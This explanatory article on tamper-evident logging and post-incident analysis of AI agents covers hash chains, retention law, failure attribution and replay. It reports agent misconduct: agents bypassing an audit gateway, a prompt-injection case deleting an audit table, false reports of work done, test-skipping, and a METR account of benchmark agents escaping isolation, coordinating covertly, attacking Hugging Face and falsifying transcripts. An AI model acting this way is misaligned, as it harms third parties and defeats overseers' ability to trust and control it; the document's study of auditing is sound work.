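Zheng and Yang find no single layout that naturally serves all of these readers. PostgreSQL is an attractive first choice because a company often already keeps its users, logins and bills there. It can store each record's parent in a field, but following a long chain of parents takes recursive queries, which can be slow in deep or branching sessions. Long texts also cause problems because PostgreSQL moves oversized values to a separate area, which keeps the main table compact but scatters a session's text. If the text stays in the main table, each page holds only a few messages and every search has to read past them.

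Software can sort requests into sessions either when a record arrives or when someone queries the records. Sorting on arrival uses processor time for every record, including the many that nobody will ever look at. ClickHouse, a database company that Zheng and Yang cite, replaced a logging pipeline that parsed and transformed records as they came in. The replacement handled 20 times the volume with less than a tenth of the processor use. However, if the software waits until someone queries the records, it has to repeat the sorting for each query.

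*TrajectoryDB* proposes a system that would design these layouts together, but Zheng and Yang do not yet have a working version to measure. For now, a team can keep one complete copy in session order as the original and build column tables and link indexes from it. The team can rebuild a damaged index from the original, so only the original needs protection against tampering.

### A hash chain with three entries

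After customer two's complaint, some people at the shop have a reason to change the log. For example, the engineer who built the memory software might want the log to record that the finance team gave a permanent rule, because then the software would not be at fault for losing the word "temporary". If the log were an ordinary database table, an engineer with the right password could delete a few words without leaving a trace.

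A hash chain makes this harder by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that approves or denies agents' tool calls, gives a typical construction. The hash of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, contentᵢ),

that is, a hash of the previous hash, the entry's number and its content. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, here 0000. With invented four-character hashes, Monday's log builds up as follows:

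1. The finance team gives its rule. The software hashes 0000, the number 1 and "use only the test ledger until the investigation ends", and gets 5e20.
2. The agent queries the ledger. The software hashes 5e20, the number 2 and "query test ledger, customer one", and gets 9b17.
3. The harness saves a note in the evening. The software hashes 9b17, the number 3 and "save note: refund work uses the test ledger", and gets c4d8.

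Now the engineer deletes "until the investigation ends" from entry 1. When a reviewer runs the check, it recomputes the hash of entry 1, gets 71f3 where the log has 5e20, and reports a break. The engineer could replace the stored hash with 71f3, but entry 2 still lists 5e20 as the hash of the previous entry. Correcting entry 2 changes its own hash, which then no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3.

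| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit, with everything recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5e20 | 71f3 |
| 2 | 9b17 | 08ce |
| 3 | c4d8 | e62a |

An engineer who edits an entry and then recomputes every later hash leaves a chain with no breaks in it. This takes very little time, even for a long log. The only remaining sign of the edit is the last hash, which is now e62a instead of c4d8. Comparing the two will reveal the change if someone recorded c4d8 on Monday evening where the engineer couldn't alter it. Without that record, the chain can't show whether the log was edited.

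The check also depends on the same entry always producing the same bytes. If two programs write identical data with the fields in a different order, the hashes will differ even though nobody has changed the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with a binary format that fixes field order and number format. The recorder also has to put parallel tool calls in sequence, so it marks them as a group to keep readers from assuming that earlier calls caused later ones.

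Signatures make it harder to rewrite the whole history. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that inspects tool calls before they run, signs each record with a key specific to the agent, and links the records in a SHA-256 chain. An intruder who can write to the database but lacks the key cannot produce valid replacements. A company that holds its own agents' keys can still sign a new history, so outsiders get less protection from signatures than the company does.

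*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives AEGIS's records its highest rating for evidence integrity, based on the system's design. It rates them lower for tracing responsibility because they identify the component that carried out an action but not everyone who delegated the task. Yuan and colleagues describe the audit trail in one short passage. They tested whether the firewall blocks attacks (it stopped all 48 in their collection), how much delay it adds and how often it flags harmless calls, but not whether the log can be altered. Microsoft also describes append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call in its control software for agents, so the technique is no longer confined to research prototypes.

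### Merkle trees and outside anchors

To prove that one entry belongs to a plain hash chain, the shop has to give the auditor every later entry up to a hash the auditor already trusts. That may be thousands of entries, many of them about other customers.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof. Suppose four entries have hashes A, B, C and D. The software hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D together to get CD, and then hashes AB and CD together to get a single root hash. To prove that the second entry belongs, the shop gives the auditor that entry, A and CD. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, combines A with B to get AB, combines AB with CD and compares the result with the root. The auditor doesn't need the text of the other three entries. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so it needs seven extra hashes for 100 entries and 20 for a million.

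Bindschaedler and colleagues use both structures. Their recorder chains individual events, collects them in batches, typically of 100, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then chains the batches. If *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, the value that stands for the log so far is

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means writing one value after the other. If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches.

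The recorder then publishes *R*ₜ somewhere the operator cannot change it, which engineers call anchoring. Someone who copies down c4d8 on Monday evening does the same thing by hand. Where to publish it depends on who might later need to trust the record.

| Where the hash goes | What a verifier has to trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage at the company | The company | Internal audits |
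| A timestamping authority, or a transparency log (a public list that only grows) | Its operator, whom both sides accept in advance | Disputes between parties that have agreed on a neutral service |
| A public blockchain | That the chain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | Disputes between parties that have agreed on nothing |

Only the 32-byte hash and a pointer to the previous one go on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network that runs on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees and the cryptocurrency's price, so the actual cost could differ considerably.

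Anchoring more often leaves less time for undetected changes. At one event per second, batches of ten leave about ten seconds of work exposed and cost about $23 on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes exposed and cost 23 cents. A company that mainly worries about its own staff secretly editing the records could email the day's last hash to its outside accountant every evening, which costs nothing but leaves up to a day of work exposed.

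Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by tampering at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The table shows the share of attempts that each version detected. In a fork, someone keeps two histories with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
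| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect edits to the final event or its deletion, because no later event existed to reveal the change. The Merkle trees detected these changes because the recorder had already sealed the last batch. No version detected a fork without an anchor, since each history is internally consistent.

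These scores mostly confirm that the code implements the mathematics correctly. Every attempt that the chain and the trees caught had left old hashes in place for comparison. An intruder who controls the whole machine can recompute those hashes too, and then only the anchor or a copy on another machine reveals the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues also did not compare their system with signed digests or timestamping services, so the test doesn't show that a company needs a blockchain.

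Recording adds little delay. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Events that closed a batch were the slowest, at about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare and sign an anchor. A production system could send anchors in the background.

### What a sound chain can still hide

A log can pass every check and still omit an important action. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log contains no sign of it. AEGIS has the same limitation for calls that bypass its software.

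In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, when an agent still had built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. The gateway's chain would still have verified, even though the action was missing from it. Kodathala recommends switching off the duplicate tools and placing the agent on a network whose only way out is the gateway. The strongest measure in the design is to keep passwords and access keys at the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials.

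*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) extends its argument to agents and defines a stricter goal, "agent nonrepudiation". The people in charge first decide which kinds of action count, such as tool calls and messages. The record must contain an entry for every such action, linking the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's position in the session. It must be impossible for anyone, including the operator, to deny or change these details unnoticed. The paper lists hash chains, signatures, isolated environments and special hardware as ways to help achieve this. A hash chain makes later changes detectable, but whether every action gets an entry depends on where the recorder is placed.

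Entries can also be false from the start. The ledger software may return the wrong rows, or an intruder may have taken over the machine that runs the harness. The recorder hashes and chains a false entry like any other, and an anchor then makes it permanent. Bindschaedler and colleagues claim protection only for entries from before the intrusion. Rerunning the agent would not show whether an entry is true, because the agent's output varies from run to run, so the guarantee covers only what the recorder wrote at the time.

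Anchoring restrains a dishonest operator only once the anchor is published, so the operator can delay an anchor and alter the log in the meantime. Someone outside the operator's company has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

Special hardware can give outsiders more reason to trust a log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a tamper-evident log with a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Even if the crew is honest and careful, investigators trust the flight recorder more because its manufacturer seals it and independent people open it. By this standard, the Agent Flight Recorder is closer to a logbook, since the operator's own software writes it. As an equivalent of the seal, the paper proposes a protected area of a processor that can certify to an outsider which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway ran the published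 code unmodified. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider this a future addition to their own system and warn that a stolen certification key, or a route outside the protected area, would still defeat it.

An anchor doesn't preserve text either. Yuan and colleagues open with an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Hidden instructions in the feedback cause it to send a database command that reads the user table and then deletes the "audit_log" table. If the command succeeds and the shop has no copy elsewhere, the published hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it. The full texts need backups on a machine that the agent can't reach.

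### How long to keep the records

The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods for which some companies must keep records. Most of the Act's duties apply to the "high-risk" category of systems, which includes many used for recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop probably falls outside that category.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. For most systems, the article does not specify the exact fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues point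 out that it also does not require hash chains or other cryptographic protection.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions with their own record-keeping duties keep the logs as part of those records. A guide from the aai-institute explains that Article 26(6) also requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

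None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, reports that the EU has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* gives the same dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this change, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

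Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it. This right does not cover data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim.

If the shop's agent is not a high-risk system, the shop can't rely on the AI Act's six-month retention requirement and needs another reason for each record it keeps. Customer two's complaint is a good reason to keep Tuesday's trace, Monday's note and the finance team's rule, but a poor one to keep customer one's emails. Once customer one and the shop have settled their dispute, she could ask the shop to delete her emails, and the shop would want to do so without losing the rest of Monday's log.

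The shop's schedule covers only its own copies. The model provider receives the prompt at every step and may keep it under separate terms. These terms vary by product and contract, and providers revise them, so the shop has to check the ones for its own account. It needs to know how long the provider keeps prompts and replies to look for abuse, and whether that period also covers stored conversations, uploaded files and caches. It should also ask whether it can get a contract with shorter retention and what happens if a court orders the provider to preserve data. The shop should keep a dated copy of the terms with the audit records, because a reviewer may later need to know which terms applied on Monday. It still needs its own records of the prompts and replies, since the provider's copy may be gone by the time a customer complains.

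### Deleting from an append-only log

If the shop removed the entries about customer one's emails, the next entry would no longer match the one before it, and an auditor could not tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. Keeping the full text in a separate store, which already shields sensitive data from most of the staff, also solves this problem because the chain covers only a hash of the text. The shop can then delete the text without changing the record.

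When a record passes its retention period, Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted text, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover a fingerprint of the text and the decision about the tool call, but not the encrypted text. In the shop's log, a reviewer would still see that the agent read an email at 10:31 on Monday and that the email's text was deleted in October.

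Deleted text may survive in old backups. If the shop encrypts each text before storing it, it can make every copy unreadable at once by destroying the key, provided that no copy of the key survives. Engineers call this crypto-erasure.

It only works if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive their keys from one master secret. The secret and the batch number produce a key for the batch, and the batch key and an event's identifier produce a key for that event:

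*K*ₜ = HKDF(master, batch *t*), *k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, event *i*),

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. This arrangement is meant for audits. The shop can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't work out the others. For deletion it is less convenient. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the same calculation will produce it again. By their own formula, the same is true of the batch key for as long as the master secret exists. Destroying the master secret would make the entire archive unreadable.

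A shop that expects erasure requests would do better with a separate random key for each customer. It could then destroy one customer's key without affecting the others. It would need to decide in advance whose key to use for texts that concern two customers. Separate keys also mean that storage by content hash saves less space, because customers can no longer share one copy of a text. The loss should be small, since most repetition comes from requests within the same session.

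Someone can recover a short, predictable text such as "refund 40 euros to customer one" from the remaining hash, by the same guessing that exposes account numbers. The software can prevent this by adding a random value to the text before hashing and deleting that value along with the text. The record's other details may also point to a person, especially if they include a customer number. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say it depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person, and the company's retention policy.

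Deleting the source may leave copies of its content in the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep any part of a transcript that was used to write a stored note for as long as the note exists, so that people can trace where the note came from. When the law requires the shop to delete that part of the transcript, the shop must also find any notes that draw on it and delete or rewrite them. Monday's note about the test ledger came from the finance team's rule and contains nothing about customer one, so the shop can erase her emails and keep both the note and its source. The shop would have to delete a note such as "customer one often disputes refunds" along with the emails.

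## Inspecting a run after something went wrong

Customer two says the shop refunded part of her order, and Tuesday's report says it did not. The reviewer has the traces of both runs and, thanks to the hash chain, some assurance that nobody has edited them since. A person can read runs this short from top to bottom, but that soon becomes impractical with longer ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), an overview of how to test and debug agents, points out that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. It is usually quicker to start from the wrong result and work backwards.

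### Working back from Tuesday's report

The reviewer first writes down the outcome that needs explaining, in a form someone else could check, such as "At 15:20 on Tuesday the agent reported that customer two had received no refunds, although the live ledger had shown a refund to her for three weeks." A question such as "Why did the agent ignore the live ledger?" is a poor start because it already contains a diagnosis. The reviewer also needs to check when the refund appeared in the ledger. If it only appeared on Wednesday morning, the report was correct when the agent sent it, and the reviewer should take the matter to the accounts department. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also puts the purpose of the analysis first.

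Next, the reviewer looks for the step that produced the false statement. Suppose that in Tuesday's run the agent queried the test ledger and got an empty result, looked up customer two's orders, and then wrote the report. It wrote "No refunds" because of the empty result. For each step, the reviewer asks whether the report would have been right if the agent had done only that step differently. A query to the live ledger would have returned the refund, so the first step produced the false statement. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail, which here is also the first step.

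But suppose the order history from the second step marked one order as "part refunded". Then the agent had evidence against its conclusion and ignored it. The reviewer should note both faults, since a check that compares the ledger with the order history might catch other mistakes too.

The reviewer then traces the inputs of the first step. The saved request contains the standing instructions, the tool definitions, Monday's note and the colleague's message, and any of them could have determined the choice of ledger. The tool definition lists two ledgers but sets no default, and only the note specifies which to use. The note's provenance fields trace it to the finance team's temporary rule. The reviewer can stop there, because a person made that rule and can explain it.

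The next step is to test the model's own account. Suppose the agent's report ends with "I checked both ledgers", but the harness logged only one query, to the test ledger. The two ledger databases also keep access logs, written by software independent of the agent, and the live ledger's log has no entry from the agent on Tuesday, so the statement is false. The model's reasoning, if available, can still suggest what to look for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning openly contained its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests.

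Finally, the reviewer states what the records leave open. For Tuesday, the findings might look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The report was wrong when the agent sent it | The report; the live ledger's history | Firm |
| The agent queried only the test ledger | The harness log; both access logs | Firm, as separate systems agree |
| Only the note told the agent which ledger to use | The saved request | Firm |
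| The note caused the choice | Inferred from the row above | Likely, but only re-running the step without the note would test it |
| Nothing left on the model server played a part | None, as the provider does not expose its cache | Unknown |

The reviewer can also immediately search every trace since Monday for the note's identifier, because other refund reports may be wrong and those customers may not have complained.

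A failure usually has several causes, and different people can fix them. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sort the causes of agent incidents into three categories. System factors lie in the agent's training and design, such as memory software that drops the limits on a rule. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information, such as the old note and the colleague's failure to name a ledger. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, such as overlooking "part refunded". They acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are unclear and advise choosing whichever one best points to a remedy.

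The shop should also turn the finding into an automatic test, such as one that fails whenever a customer report relies on the test ledger. According to Huo and colleagues, developers rarely do this. They look at traces in one product and keep their tests in another.

### How often models find the faulty step

A company with thousands of runs would like a model to do this work. Since 2025, researchers have tested models on collections of failed runs in which the faulty step is already marked. One of the first, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from two systems of cooperating agents, all using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Who&When's creators tried giving a model the whole trace at once, giving the model one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contained the fault.

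*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared the published results with rules that require no reading, such as always naming the last step. The table shows how often each approach named the right step.

| Part of Who&When | Runs scored | Initial result, 2025 | Best published result in their 2026 comparison | Best rule that reads nothing |
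|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | 126 | 25.5% | 52% | 16% (always the first step) |
| Hand-crafted | 58 | 8.8% | 28% | 12% (always the last step) |

On the hand-crafted runs, the initial result was worse than always naming the last step. The best methods of 2026 clearly beat the simple rules, but they still miss about half the faults in one part and nearly three quarters in the other. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports the highest step accuracy on both parts among the methods it compares. It too finds that naming the step is much harder than naming the agent responsible.

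*Who Broke the System* (2026) measured how far guesses by a small model, Qwen-7B, were from the marked step. On the hand-crafted runs, many guesses were more than 30 steps away, which would send a reviewer to the wrong part of the trace.

A high score can also mean little. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. In three of their sets, always naming the last step was right in 67 to 96 per cent of cases, more often than any method they tested. This happened because an agent that gives up has not made the goal unreachable, so no step was decisive, and the label goes by convention to the step where it gave up. They replayed 596 failures and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66.

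Part of the models' poor performance therefore comes from disagreement about what "the faulty step" means. When Naagarajan and Streif told one model about the convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41 to 85 per cent. Reviewers can also disagree about the meaning, which is another reason to write the question down first.

TRAIL, the other starting point from 2025, allows several errors per run. People marked 841 errors in 148 traces of research and programming tasks, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that each error has a location, a category, supporting evidence and a level of impact. Naagarajan and Streif checked 143 of the traces and found more than one marked error in 81 per cent of them, with an average of four. Tuesday's run is typical in having more than one error, the wrong ledger and the overlooked order status.

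Models also do badly at finding all the faulty steps in long programming runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), about 17 per cent of the steps that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged without special tools were actually faulty, and it found about 16 per cent of all the faulty steps. Its combined score fell from 17.7 on easy runs to 13.2 on hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, so newer ones may do better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) offers a harder test for them, with 1,423 real runs, 885 of them failed, in which people have verified the first mistake.

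None of this measures how well people do, since these collections mostly use human labels as the answer key.

Investigators need to know that a run failed before they can locate the fault. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, success depended on the final state of a database, and the agent could end a failed run as politely as a successful one. One model they tested as a judge declared 99 per cent of runs failures. Their own monitor, which compares the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs, ranked a failed run as more likely to have failed than a successful one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

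Even so, most of the monitor's alarms would be false. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail and the monitor may flag a tenth of the good ones, it flags about 105 runs, and about six of them are real failures. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from a provider does not have. A customer complaint is a much better lead for the shop.

### Turning a trace into a graph

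A trace lists events in order, but the reviewer wants to know which event depended on which. Several research tools draw these links.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside OpenAI's Codex. It copies the session's transcript and breaks it into records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work, groups those into phases such as "inspect" or "validate", and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can click on a claim in the agent's final answer, follow the "supports" links to a table or a test result, and open the original record behind it.

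Two sessions illustrate this. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph connected its conclusions to the plot, the script that drew the plot, and an earlier version of the script that had crashed. In the other, an agent added a function to a programming library, and its final message reported one passing test run. The graph showed that the first tests had covered only the main behaviour, and that the agent had later added a safeguard for missing data and a separate test for it. A reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

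The demonstrations show that the software can build such graphs and that following the links can be useful. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graph helps reviewers find more faults than a plain log does, or find them faster. They warn that the groups and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong because a model chose them, and that nobody has yet checked whether the same session produces the same graph twice. A missing link could be a fault in the agent's work or in the graph, so the tool keeps the original records available.

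Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, rely more on exact matches. Their software works from existing logs and collects identifying strings, such as file names and web addresses, from each tool result. If *K*(*e*ⱼ) is the set of strings that identify result *j*, the software links it to a later call *i* when

*K*(*e*ⱼ) ∩ refs(*c*ᵢ) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*,

that is, when the arguments of the later call contain at least one of those strings. It stores looser matches, such as a shared search term, as candidates, and a language model may then propose changes to the graph. The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reviewer can decide to trust only the exact ones. The software can also merge the graphs of several runs. In one example, the merged graph showed that two lower-scoring runs had made extra tool calls that the best run did without.

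The evidence for accuracy is thin so far. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten traces and call the first results promising, but they give no figures. They have not assessed the software on very long traces or large collections.

Neither tool would solve the refund case alone. AgentTrails builds its graph around tool calls, but the harness loaded Monday's note without a tool call, so Tuesday's graph would probably begin at the query and omit the note. LEDGER could include the note if it appeared in the transcript, but LEDGER builds each graph from a single session, so the graph would not link the note back to Monday.

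### Reading logs when agents are evaluated

Companies often choose an agent by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should trust such a score until someone has read the logs of the runs that produced it.

A score can be an inaccurate measure of an agent's ability. In one programming benchmark, agents found the correct fix in the project's version history, which raised their scores. In another, a marking bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16 per cent worse than it was. Even a correct score may not predict how the agent will do in a real job, and it can hide harm the agent caused along the way. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An agent that fails because of a typing error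 also gets the same zero as one that deletes a customer's account.

Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and has to follow a written policy. The usual measure is the chance that an agent would pass the same task *k* times out of *k*, averaged over *T* tasks. If the agent passed task *i* in *c*ᵢ of *n*ᵢ attempts, the estimate is

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*ᵢ, *k*),

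where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models with *k* = 5. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs and judged whether the answers deserved a pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the marking.

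Removing the faulty half of the tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Some of this rise was inevitable because the search began with tasks that had very low scores, and removing those raises the average. The figures imply that the models averaged about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks. The list of errors is stronger evidence that the tasks were faulty, especially since another team had already found many of the same errors. A benchmark with faults in half its tasks is a poor basis for choosing an agent, regardless of the corrected score.

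The logs also showed a difference between models that was not visible in their scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A shop would want to know this before letting either model handle refunds. However, Kirgis and colleagues also predict that some models would "degrade catastrophically" with real customers, and 13 tasks with simulated ones are too few to support that.

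Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not replace reading logs, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and people discovered many of the known ones by reading logs. How an agent succeeded may not matter for a finished job, but it matters in a benchmark, which is supposed to predict how the agent will do on later tasks. An agent that copied the answer may fail a later task where there is no answer to copy.

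Log analysis at scale depends on language models, which cost money and make mistakes of their own. I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one defined behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps.

That fits the results above. Models are bad at finding the cause of a failure, but "did the agent grant a refund against the policy?" is a narrower question. The model still needs the policy and the relevant tool results to answer it, and people should compare its answers with their own on a sample of logs that nobody used to write its instructions.

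### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack test software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

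The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI gave them the roughly $400,000 in API credits that the analysis used, or about $300 per transcript.

The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which was good evidence of why they attacked Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they reached each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents' reasoning was poor evidence of how the system worked.

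The investigators also estimated how much their records left out. OpenAI's first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of intrusion, so they could not tell from it what the other agents had done. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one, and estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity. The shop could do the same by picking 100 random queries from the ledger's access log and looking for each in the agent's traces.

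The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description.

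GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR noticed no case of it lying in the analysis but cannot rule this out. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The work was also difficult to check because the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

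OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR kept the right to state whether important information was missing. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except in the places METR marks.

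OpenAI also published its own report. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. Because OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, agreement between the two is not necessarily independent confirmation.

Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They objected that the investigators could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and that they relied on a model that had joined the attack. Some did not consider the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and decides whether METR gets access in future.

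According to its report, METR took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more data when the first sets proved incomplete. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and emphasis, but the limits on its scope matter more. The seven questions did not include whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern.

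## Replaying a run

The reviewer at the shop could not tell from the records whether Monday's note caused the wrong query. To find out, the shop would have to run that step again without the note, which engineers would call a replay. They also use that word for three other operations, which need different material and can be used to prove different things.

### Four kinds of replay

| Operation | What runs | What it needs | What it can show |
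|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing the record | Nothing | The saved requests, replies and tool results | What the harness recorded at each step |
| Re-executing the harness | The harness, with recorded responses in place of the model and tools | The same code and settings, and every response in order | Whether this code turns those responses into the same prompts and actions |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | Everything after the saved state | The saved state, a matching environment, and a list of actions already taken | Whether the agent can still finish the job |
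| Branching | Everything after one step, with one thing changed | The exact state before that step, and several runs with and without the change | Whether the change alters how often an outcome occurs |

Re-execution is good for finding faults in the harness. If ordinary code cut the word "temporary" from Monday's note, re-executing the run will cut it again, and an engineer can watch it happen. But if a model wrote the note, re-execution only returns the words the model wrote the first time.

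*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "replay" in yet another sense. The paper's software records the tool calls of a routine job once, such as fetching the weather and adding it to a log, and then repeats them on a schedule without the model. This saves money on routine jobs, but it isn't a way to study a past run. The repeated calls are real, so this method shouldn't be used for actions like refunds, which would be issued again.

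### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. At temperature zero it always takes the likeliest, so the same request should get the same reply, but on most hosted services it doesn't. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common reply came back only 78 times.

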